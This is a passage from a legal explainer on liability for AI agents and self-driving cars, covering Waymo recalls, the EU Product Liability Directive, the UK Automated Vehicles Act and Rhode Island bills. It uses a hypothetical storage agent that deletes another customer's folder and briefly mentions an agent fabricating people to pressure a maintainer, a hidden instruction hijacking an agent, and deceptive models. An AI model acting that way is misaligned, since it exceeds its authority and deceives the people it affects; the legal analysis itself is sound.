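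Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a good average safety record does not excuse a pattern of specific failures. The school bus case supports them. Waymo received its 12 citations within about seven weeks, when its cars probably drove some 14 million miles, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. None involved a collision. Waymo's crash rate over those weeks would have been the same if every car had waited for every bus, so the rate could reveal the problem only after a car hit a child.

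An average crash rate also doesn't show who bears the risk. Most of the people who benefit from a low rate are passengers and other road users, while the danger from these failures falls on schoolchildren and construction workers, who did not choose to take that risk.

Defect law is closer to Koopman and Widen's position than to Waymo's. In *Pitman Arms*, the court found the risk from the Cadillacs' steering unreasonable even though GM's expert predicted only two injuries, and it did not ask whether Cadillacs were safer overall than other cars. Waymo seems to accept this in practice, since it recalled its software for the school bus problem even after its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

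The overall record matters more when a regulator chooses a remedy. An update leaves the cars in service, so the public keeps whatever benefit they bring. A freeway ban sends some passengers to human drivers and others onto slower streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so it could cause more injuries than it prevents. California can't judge whether it would from the crash rate of Waymo's whole fleet, because most of the fleet's driving has been on city streets. The state would need to compare Waymo's freeway crashes with those of human drivers on freeways, and also count near misses with road crews.

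## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

None of these recalls compensated anybody. In the European Union, people harmed by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer, and the EU has just rewritten the law on those claims with software in mind.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. Manufacturers must pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. A directive does not bind companies directly, so each of the 27 member states must transpose the PLD (write it into national law) by 9 December 2026. Article 3 stops them from giving victims more or less protection than the PLD does, apart from a few permitted choices. The PLD has 64 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create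 a rule by itself.

### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Under recital 13, software counts whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The storage agent is therefore clearly a product in the EU, while American courts are still deciding feature by feature whether an app is one.

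Information is not a product, however, and recital 13 gives the contents of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when it held that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

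Chatbot developers will probably cite that case when somebody sues over bad medical advice. A claimant could reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas a chatbot is software that composes its advice while running, and that under recital 13 software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it. The question doesn't arise for the storage agent, because it deleted something rather than giving advice.

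The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a hobbyist who publishes a free and open-source file-cleaning program. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) suspects that the PLD would cover even a free tool on a company's website, because the business context matters more than the price.

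That reasoning could apply to many "open" AI models, since companies often release them to attract customers to other products or services. Some of these models may not qualify as open source anyway. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Many AI developers publish only a model's weights, under a restrictive licence.

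### When the model is a component

The company that built the storage agent is the product's manufacturer, and the general-purpose model inside it is a component. Article 8 also makes the developer of a defective component liable if the component made the agent defective and the agent's builder integrated it or agreed to its integration. Under Article 12, the stranger can then collect the full sum from either company.

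The model's developer has a defence if the fault lies in the agent's design or the builder's instructions. If the builder gave the agent access to the whole server and left out a confirmation step, the developer could argue that its model was sound. That argument is weaker if the developer advertised the model for unsupervised work on people's files. The American rule on components leads to a similar dispute, but a European builder cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because it is liable for any defective component it chose to integrate. A company that builds a product on a hobbyist's free model is liable for the model's defects, and the hobbyist is not.

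A small software company and a larger manufacturer can agree that, if the manufacturer compensates victims, it will not reclaim the money from the software company. The agreement does not affect the victims' own claims.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as a manufacturer. This could apply to a firm that retrains a published model for a new purpose. The firm would escape liability if it proved that the damage came from a part of the product it had not changed. That may be impossible with a neural network, because retraining can alter any of the network's behaviour.

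Many model developers are based outside the EU. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, a stranger harmed by the product can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the manufacturer. The representative that the AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint might count as an authorised representative for this purpose, though the directive does not settle this.

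The firm that told the agent to free some storage is not liable under the directive, because it only used the product. The stranger would have to sue the firm under national law and would usually have to prove fault.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

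- how the manufacturer presents the product, and its characteristics, such as its design, labelling and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning or acquire new features after release;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it;
- the time when it was released or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the time when that control ended;
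- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity;
- any recall or other safety measure by an authority or a company in the supply chain;
- the specific needs of its intended users;
- if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it does not depend on what a particular customer knew. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration, so a developer should expect users to approve deletions without reading them.

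A safer competing product or a later, safer version is not enough to prove a defect. A recall counts as evidence, but under recital 34 it does not create a presumption of defect. If Waymo's school bus recall had happened in Europe, lawyers for an injured child could have cited it as evidence, but it would not have guaranteed that they won.

Recital 32 applies the test to software that learns. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Read on its own, the recital would make the developer liable for every folder its agent wrongly deletes.

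A narrower reading is more likely. The sentence follows one about products that keep learning after release, so it seems mainly meant to stop a manufacturer from denying responsibility for what its product learned later. Many models don't learn this way, because their weights stay fixed until the developer releases an update. If the storage agent already treated neighbours' folders as spare space on the day of its release, the stranger can rely on Article 7 directly, without recital 32.

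The 40 people a year who lose files despite the confirmation step are still the harder case. They can argue under Article 7 that everybody is entitled to expect a storage program to leave other customers' files alone. The article does not require them to propose a better design or show that it would have been worth its cost.

The 1985 directive used almost the same test, and courts disagreed about how to apply it. In 2001 an English judge ruled for people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though no test could have found the virus for part of the period in question. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice instead considered which safety measures were technically possible and reasonable, an approach much closer to negligence. In 2016 another English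 judge also rejected the idea that the cost of avoiding a danger is irrelevant.

The 40 victims would probably win under the blood decision but might well lose under the German one. The blood case is an imperfect precedent for them because an infected bag differed from the other bags, while every copy of the agent is the same. But that sameness helps them under Recital 30, which lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. One victim's success could therefore make the other claims much easier.

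### Getting hold of the evidence

The stranger does not know the agent's error rate or why it chose that folder, and many European countries have no equivalent of the broad exchange of documents before an American trial. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

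The server's records would probably make the stranger's claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to produce the agent's log, its test results and earlier complaints. Recital 42 also covers documents the defendant must create by compiling evidence it already has, such as a count of the wrongful deletions recorded in two million logs. It does not mention running new tests. The defendant can request evidence too, and here it would want to know whether the stranger had a backup.

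National laws will treat these requests differently. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that Denmark's draft lets courts order a party to compile new documents, while Finland's draft covers only existing material and rules out fines for refusing.

### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier with presumptions, which a court must apply unless the defendant disproves them. A court presumes that the product is defective if:

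- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The stranger would compare the deletion to the bottle, while the developer would argue that the agent did what the firm told it to do and what the server allowed. The recital seems meant for cases where nobody seriously disputes the defect, so a court might side with the developer.

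If the stranger establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A wrongly deleted folder should easily qualify as typical damage from a missing confirmation step.

The presumption in Article 10(4) will matter most for AI. It applies if, even after any disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why its characteristics make the case hard to prove.

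This helps when a developer keeps poor records. If the developer has no log to disclose, the stranger can argue that its absence makes proof excessively difficult. An expert could then run the agent on a similar server and show that it sometimes deletes other people's folders. That would be decent evidence that the product is likely to be defective, even if nobody could explain any of the deletions.

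How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. American claimants in civil cases already need to show only that their version is more likely than not, but according to recital 48, national laws in Europe often demand a high degree of probability. The presumption therefore works partly by lowering the European standard towards the American one.

Business groups worry about vague terms in the PLD. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, notes that the PLD does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". It also reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, which Recital 48 expressly aims to avoid. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary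 difficulty might be enough to trigger a presumption. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether dropping the word is compatible with Article 3.

### How a breach of the AI Act helps a claimant

The presumption about mandatory safety requirements connects the PLD to the AI Act. If a provider breaks one of the Act's safety rules and the rule exists to prevent the harm that followed, the court presumes a defect. The provider must then prove its product was safe, even if the claimant does not know what went wrong.

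The clearest candidates are the rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that these include duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Providers must also build in automatic logging, and recital 46 counts the lack of a legally required log as grounds for the presumption. But the postponed high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a claimant cannot yet rely on a breach of them.

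The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but they will rarely help claimants. A developer that fails to publish a summary of its training data breaks the Act, but that duty was never meant to protect anybody's files. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is more promising because it concerns safety. A victim of a large disaster could argue that it is a mandatory safety requirement, but the stranger would struggle to show that it is meant to prevent the loss of a single folder. American courts limit negligence per se in much the same way.

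Complying with the AI Act does not protect the developer from liability. A court can take compliance into account under Article 7, but the only related defence is that a legal requirement caused the defect. That defence would cover a law that forced the agent to delete files without asking, but not the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### Defects that appear after release

The defendant has to prove any Article 11 defence it relies on. One defence is that the defendant never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which covers most internal tests. But the PLD's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, and "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use in the EU before any sale. A developer that used an unreleased agent for business in its Dublin office might therefore be liable for files the agent deleted.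 That would go further than American product liability, which probably does not cover internal use.

Another defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the manufacturer released the product. This makes sense for products such as a kettle that a customer has repaired badly. Software manufacturers cannot use this defence if they still control the product and the defect comes from their software, an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control.

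The developer of a hosted model nearly always controls its updates, so it cannot escape liability by showing that an agent was safe until an update made it unsafe. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after new software changed how they predicted traffic. Under the PLD, it would not have been a defence that this fault arose after the cars entered service. Recital 51 clarifies that the PLD does not require anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer that stops supplying them is liable for the consequences, but not if the owner failed to install an update the manufacturer had supplied.

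### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence is the most disputed. Under it, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Recital 52 defines that state of knowledge as the most advanced accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

The term "accessible" comes from a 1997 Court of Justice case. The court's adviser contrasted American research published in an international English-language journal with research that an academic in Manchuria published in a local Chinese-language journal. A manufacturer might reasonably have missed the Manchurian research. AI developers would find it hard to make that excuse, because AI researchers usually publish their findings online in English within days.

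The defence covers only defects that nobody could discover, so a discoverable defect falls outside it even if nobody could fix it. This closes some of the gap that Weil sees in American negligence law. If a developer knows from testing that its agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, it cannot use the defence by showing that nobody knows how to lower that rate. That fact might still matter earlier, when a court decides what safety the public is entitled to expect.

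The agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer is a better candidate for this defence. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and before AISI published its report, a developer could have used it to argue that no available test would have revealed such behaviour. A claimant would reply that researchers had warned about deceptive models for years. The outcome would depend on how precisely the court described the defect, a problem that also arises with foreseeability in negligence.

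The directive also seems to require a developer to keep up with research for as long as it can update the model. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge when the manufacturer released the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might read "or" as letting it choose the earlier date, but Recital 52 refers only to the period of control. If knowledge from that whole period counts, a developer that releases a model in January 2027 and still runs it in June would have no defence for behaviour that researchers had described in between.

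Article 18 lets member states remove the defence. A state that already excludes it can continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants to newly exclude it may do so only for specific types of product, must justify the exclusion by a public interest such as health or security, and generally has to wait six months for the Commission's opinion.

Finland's draft, like its existing law, has no development-risk defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that had chosen to keep the defence by August: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions, such as Germany, which excludes genetically engineered products from the defence. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Sweden, for the same undiscoverable defect in an AI agent.

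### What the stranger would recover

The PLD compensates only natural persons, so a company could not claim for the deleted folder. The stranger can claim despite never having used the agent. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes.

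The family photographs may therefore be covered, but the client work is not. The boundary is stricter for data than for property, because the directive covers a laptop used for both work and leisure but not a file used for both. If the stranger were a photographer who had put one of the family pictures in a portfolio, that picture would probably be excluded.

Even for the photographs, the compensation could be small. Recital 20 includes the cost of recovering or restoring data, so if a specialist could reconstruct the pictures for €600, the stranger could claim that amount. The old rules left the first €500 of property damage uncompensated, and it was doubtful that they covered data at all.

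If the photographs cannot be recovered, the loss is mostly emotional, and the PLD requires compensation for such losses only where national law allows it. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft applied the country's general civil law, which mostly limits this compensation to injuries to a person's body, health or liberty. A German stranger might be compensated only for the cost of trying to recover the photographs.

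The lost fees from the client work also cannot be recovered, because they result from damage to professional data, which is excluded, and because pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability (recital 24). The victim of an agent that made a bad purchase or agreed to an expensive sponsorship would have no claim under the PLD either.

The stranger's failure to keep a backup could reduce the award, because Article 13 lets a court take the injured person's fault into account. Other people's fault does not reduce it, so if a rival hid an instruction in a document and the agent was defective because it followed the instruction, the developer would still owe the stranger the whole sum.

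Article 13 would have greatly increased the compensation Tesla owed the bystanders in the Key Largo crash. The jury put their losses at $129 million and Tesla's share at $42.6 million, because it found the driver mostly to blame. Under the PLD, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the bystanders full compensation and would then have to seek some of it from the driver. It would not owe the $200 million in punitive damages, since the PLD provides only for compensation.

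### If somebody is injured

Suppose instead that the deleted folder belonged to a company that reminds people with diabetes to take their insulin. The reminders stop, and a self-employed translator misses several doses and spends two weeks in hospital.

The company still cannot claim for its files. The translator can claim for medical costs and the income lost during those two weeks, because both result from a personal injury. The reminder company's lack of a backup does not reduce what the agent's manufacturer owes, although the translator might have a separate claim against the reminder company.

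| Loss, if the agent was defective | Does the PLD cover it? |
|---|---|
| Cost of recovering the family photographs | Yes |
| Grief at losing the photographs | Only if national law compensates it |
| Client work and the fees for it | No |
| Translator's medical costs and lost income | Yes |
| Translator's pain and suffering | Only if national law compensates it |

The directive could treat the translator and the stranger very differently even if they lost the same amount of income. Putting bodily injury first is reasonable, but it means the main European law on defective software largely doesn't cover damage to people's work, which is the most common kind of damage an agent causes.

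The directive counts medically recognised harm to psychological health as personal injury. Someone who developed clinical depression after losing the only pictures of a dead child might have a claim, with a doctor's evidence. Ordinary distress would not be enough. The same provision could help people who say a chatbot damaged their mental health, if courts accept that the chatbot's output is more than information.

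The 1985 directive allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries, but the revised directive does not. A developer whose agent harmed thousands of patients in the same way could therefore face claims with no upper limit.

### Deadlines and older products

A claimant has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. This start date helps people harmed by AI, who may take a long time to find out which model was involved. They must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

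A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 an update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and increases the risk or creates a new one. A small bug fix would not qualify, but giving a chatbot the power to delete files might if the developer had not planned for it.

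The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products released before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the mistake in May.

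Products put on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. If the storage agent went on sale in October 2026 and deletes the folder in January 2027, the stranger has to argue that software was a product under the old law, and probably gets no compensation for the lost data. This limit matters less for AI than for cars or lifts, because developers replace their models often. By the end of 2027, few people are likely to be using a model released before the deadline, except those who downloaded one.

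### Which countries are ready

As of 6 December 2026, three days before the deadline, most member states do not appear to have transposed the PLD. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* found in September that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and that twelve others had drafts. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) describes it in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

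| Latest reported stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft only | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| No draft reported | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Spain |

The table's entries for countries other than Germany and Austria date from September or earlier, so some of those countries may have acted since. Austria is almost certain to be late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament for consultation in October, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not introduced a bill.

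The Commission can bring proceedings against a state that misses the directive's deadline. When states missed deadlines for other directives in September, the Commission sent them letters of formal notice and gave them two months to reply (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

That does not help a victim immediately. Under settled EU case law, a directive that a state has not transposed cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and some might treat software as a product that way. It would be much harder to read a right to compensation for deleted data into a statute that never mentions data. A victim who loses money because the state was late may be able to sue the state instead, but that is a lot of effort to recover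 €600 for deleted photographs.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, on the same day in September 2022 as the revised PLD. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have made existing national claims easier to prove, without creating a new kind of liability. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

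The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered people and losses that the PLD leaves out. Companies and victims of discrimination or purely financial loss could have relied on it wherever national law already gave them a claim. They could have sued the firm that deployed an AI system as well as its manufacturer.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped the stranger modestly in claiming for the client work. The storage agent is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rules would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The stranger would still have had to prove that the developer or the firm was careless, which is usually the hardest part. Without the directive, that claim depends entirely on national law. The PLD leaves such claims in place, although Faegre Drinker wrote in June that it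 was unsettled whether German victims could still bring a fault-based claim alongside one under the new rules.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups disagree about doing so, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Recent incidents have also drawn attention to harm during testing, before a product reaches the market.

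The PLD already covers the charger, so the deleted client work makes a better case for a second law, provided that the new law does more than the withdrawn proposal to help victims prove fault.

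## Judging an AI system as if a person had acted

Most of the rules described so far require the stranger to identify an engineer's lapse or a flaw in the agent's design. Under a different kind of rule, the court would instead ask whether deleting the folder would have been wrongful if a person had done it and, if so, hold a company liable.

### Employers and their employees

The law already makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. This rule, called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), is the most common form of vicarious liability, which is liability for somebody else's wrong. If a removal company's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless and was working at the time, but does not need the company's training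 records.

An employer is usually not liable for a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for some purpose of their own, but remains liable for a "detour", such as stopping for coffee between deliveries. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its user's plan to an employee on a frolic or detour. The storage agent doesn't seem to have been on a frolic, because it deleted the folder to do what the firm had asked. It did the job badly, and an employer is normally liable for harm an employee causes that way.

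The doctrine does not apply directly to software, because there is no employee. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that legal agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. An AI system is legally property, so it cannot agree to anything. It also owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no wrong for which a company could be liable.

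Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more optimistic. They think respondeat superior and similar doctrines can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without making the system a legal person. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating blame, never just a description of someone's state of mind. This is a good argument for extending the doctrine, but a court would still have to do so.

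If the AI system were a legal person, a court could treat it as the employee whose wrongdoing the company must answer for. The European Parliament once recommended exploring that status for the most sophisticated robots. Critics replied that companies could avoid liability by shifting it to an artificial person with no money. Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

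The comparison with employment also leaves it unclear which company should pay. The firm set the agent's task, as an employer would, but the developer shaped its behaviour. When one company lends another a worker, courts often ask which of them controlled the work that went wrong. The firm could give the agent instructions but could not retrain it to stop treating other people's folders as spare space.

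### The computer driver

The idea is easiest to apply to driving because courts have long judged whether drivers were careful. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If an automated system drove negligently and caused a loss, the victim could sue its manufacturer for negligence. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) sets the standard at the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

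The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows how this would simplify a case. Mukherjee and Chang analyse it as a design defect, so they compare Cruise's software with that of Waymo and Mobileye, whose published documents called for a car to come to a safe stop after a collision. Under the computer driver rule, a jury would only need to decide whether an attentive driver who had just hit a pedestrian would have moved the car without finding out where she was. It would not need to consider why the software treated the crash as a side impact.

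The manufacturer would keep the usual defences, so a pedestrian who ran into the road could receive less compensation. Koopman and Widen add a rule that when a car hands control back to a person, that person could not be found contributorily negligent during a specified part of the handover. Without this rule, a manufacturer could blame a driver who had two seconds to avoid a crash that the computer had already made almost certain.

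The proposal would also preserve the division in American road law between the federal government, which regulates vehicles, and the states, which regulate drivers. If driving software counted only as equipment, the states could lose much of their say over how cars behave on their roads. Product liability would remain available, but Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, argues that it should not be the only remedy for everyday mishaps, because few people with a dented door could afford to hire an expert on neural networks.

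### The British Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must take general responsibility for ensuring that each vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.

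Under the as-if test in section 44, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if an individual were in control. The government can then fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or make it compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. The government doesn't have to show that the company broke any other requirement. However, the company escapes these measures if a separately licensed operator's breach was the sole cause of the infraction.

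In the Waymo school bus cases, a power like this would have let the regulator act on any single illegal pass, without proving a defect or an unreasonable risk.

People injured by a self-driving vehicle have a separate route to compensation under a 2018 Act. The vehicle's insurer pays them first and then recovers the money, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024).

Most of the 2024 Act's scheme is not yet operating. Part 1, which contains the safety principles and the infraction test, was still not in force in June 2026. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, with a few exceptions, according to Digital Policy Alert. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on marketing driver-assistance systems as self-driving will follow on 7 January 2027. The government planned to implement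 the whole Act in 2026 but has postponed this to late 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

### Rhode Island's bill

Rhode Island's legislature has considered applying the idea to AI in general, through matching bills (S0358 and H 5224) that Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced in early 2025. Gu says the bills target accidental harm that the user never intended (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, supported the proposal.

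Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer would be strictly liable, however careful it had been, if three conditions were met:

- its model injured somebody who was not using it, in a way that would count as harm in an ordinary negligence claim;
- the model's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it;
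- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with many versions derived from them. It excluded defamation. A developer could defend itself by proving either that the model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, or that there had been a "capabilities failure", in which the model did less than its user expected but nothing that would be wrongful in a person.

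The bill used the words "strictly liable", but the liability it described was closer to an employer's liability for an employee's negligence than to the strict liability that applies to dynamite. A developer could be liable however careful it had been, but only if the model's conduct fell below a human standard.

A Senate committee held S0358 for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June. Carson tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which has no size threshold and covers users as well as strangers. According to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), the House committee held that bill for further study on 26 March.

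The new bill could leave some victims worse off than they are now. It makes meeting the human standard an "absolute defense", even against existing common-law claims. Suppose a careful person would have made the same mistake as the model, but the developer negligently left out a cheap automatic check that would have caught it. The victim can sue for negligence today but could not under H 8052. The defence also refers to a "covered model", a term the new bill no longer defines.

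### A technician in the agent's place

Suppose a human technician, told to free some storage, deletes a neighbour's folder without checking whose it is. A jury would probably call that careless. It may also be conversion, the tort of taking or destroying someone else's property. The technician need not know that the property is someone else's. New York's highest court accepted in 2007 that conversion can cover electronic records. A person whose folder was deleted by an AI agent could therefore satisfy the bill's central condition without knowing the agent's error rate or proposing a better design.

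TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026), a letter from a technology industry group, objects that holding developers liable regardless of care removes their incentive to invest in safety. The storage figures suggest that the incentive would remain, because a developer that paid for every wrongful deletion would save money by adding the confirmation step.

A low error rate would not protect the developer from liability. With the confirmation step, the agent wrongly deletes files once in 50,000 tasks, and few technicians could match that. But courts judge negligence by the particular act, so a driver with thirty years of safe driving is still liable for carelessly hitting a cyclist.

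Some of the 40 might still lose under H 5224 because someone at the firm had approved the deletion. If the agent had said plainly that the folder belonged to another customer, the firm could have anticipated the loss, and the stranger would have to sue the firm for negligence. If the agent had described the folder as old temporary files, the developer would remain liable.

The bill would not have changed what counts as harm. A court would still award little for the photographs' emotional value, and the claim for lost fees would still depend on whether erased data is damaged property.

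### Which human to imagine

TechNet also argues that a human standard is unworkable for general-purpose models, because they do so many different things. But a court would need only the standard for the job the model was doing when it caused the harm. Courts already have separate standards for surgeons, electricians and ordinary members of the public. A professional system administrator would check who owned a folder and whether a backup existed, but an office worker clearing a shared drive might do neither. Since the developer sells its agent to do an administrator's work, the administrator's standard seems right.

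Choosing a human comparison is harder when the model's role is unclear. A companion chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager could be compared to a friend or to a therapist. A friend generally has no legal duty to get help, while a therapist has to meet professional standards. Megan Garcia's allegation that the chatbot told her son to "come home" would be serious under either comparison. Her allegation that it did not suggest he seek help would be much stronger if the court compared it to a therapist. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by tying the standard to how the developer presents the product, though developers would then have a reason to describe their products modestly.

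### Intent without a mind

Liability for some wrongs depends on what a person knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that this requirement might shield the use of AI programs from liability, because the programs do not have intentions as humans do. They recommend objective standards of conduct. Such standards work well for negligence, but fraud normally requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true.

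The British Act treats the imaginary driver's mental state as unprovable, so the test excludes any offence that requires proof of intent or knowledge. By contrast, Rhode Island's H 5224 would have presumed that the model had whatever mental state a person taking similar actions would have had, unless the developer persuaded the jury otherwise with evidence. The developer could not have argued that AI systems cannot have mental states.

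The British and Rhode Island methods could give different results for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Under the British method, the tip would not be an offence, because Pennsylvania's law requires the person making the report to know it is false. Under Rhode Island's method, a jury could find that anybody who makes up information about a murder knows it is made up. Anthropic might reply that its model had been told to invent example tasks, so a person in its place could have thought that nobody would act on the form.

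AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects that the presumption of intent would make claims much easier to win. TechNet calls the presumption an unworkable fiction, because models generate outputs from statistical patterns. But juries cannot observe a person's intentions either. They infer them from conduct, and the presumption would let them do the same here without believing that the model has a mind. TechNet's objection is stronger against punitive damages, which punish a guilty state of mind. The bill left open whether presumed intent could justify them, and it would be hard to defend punishing a careful company for intent that was only presumed.

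### Inhuman errors and superhuman tasks

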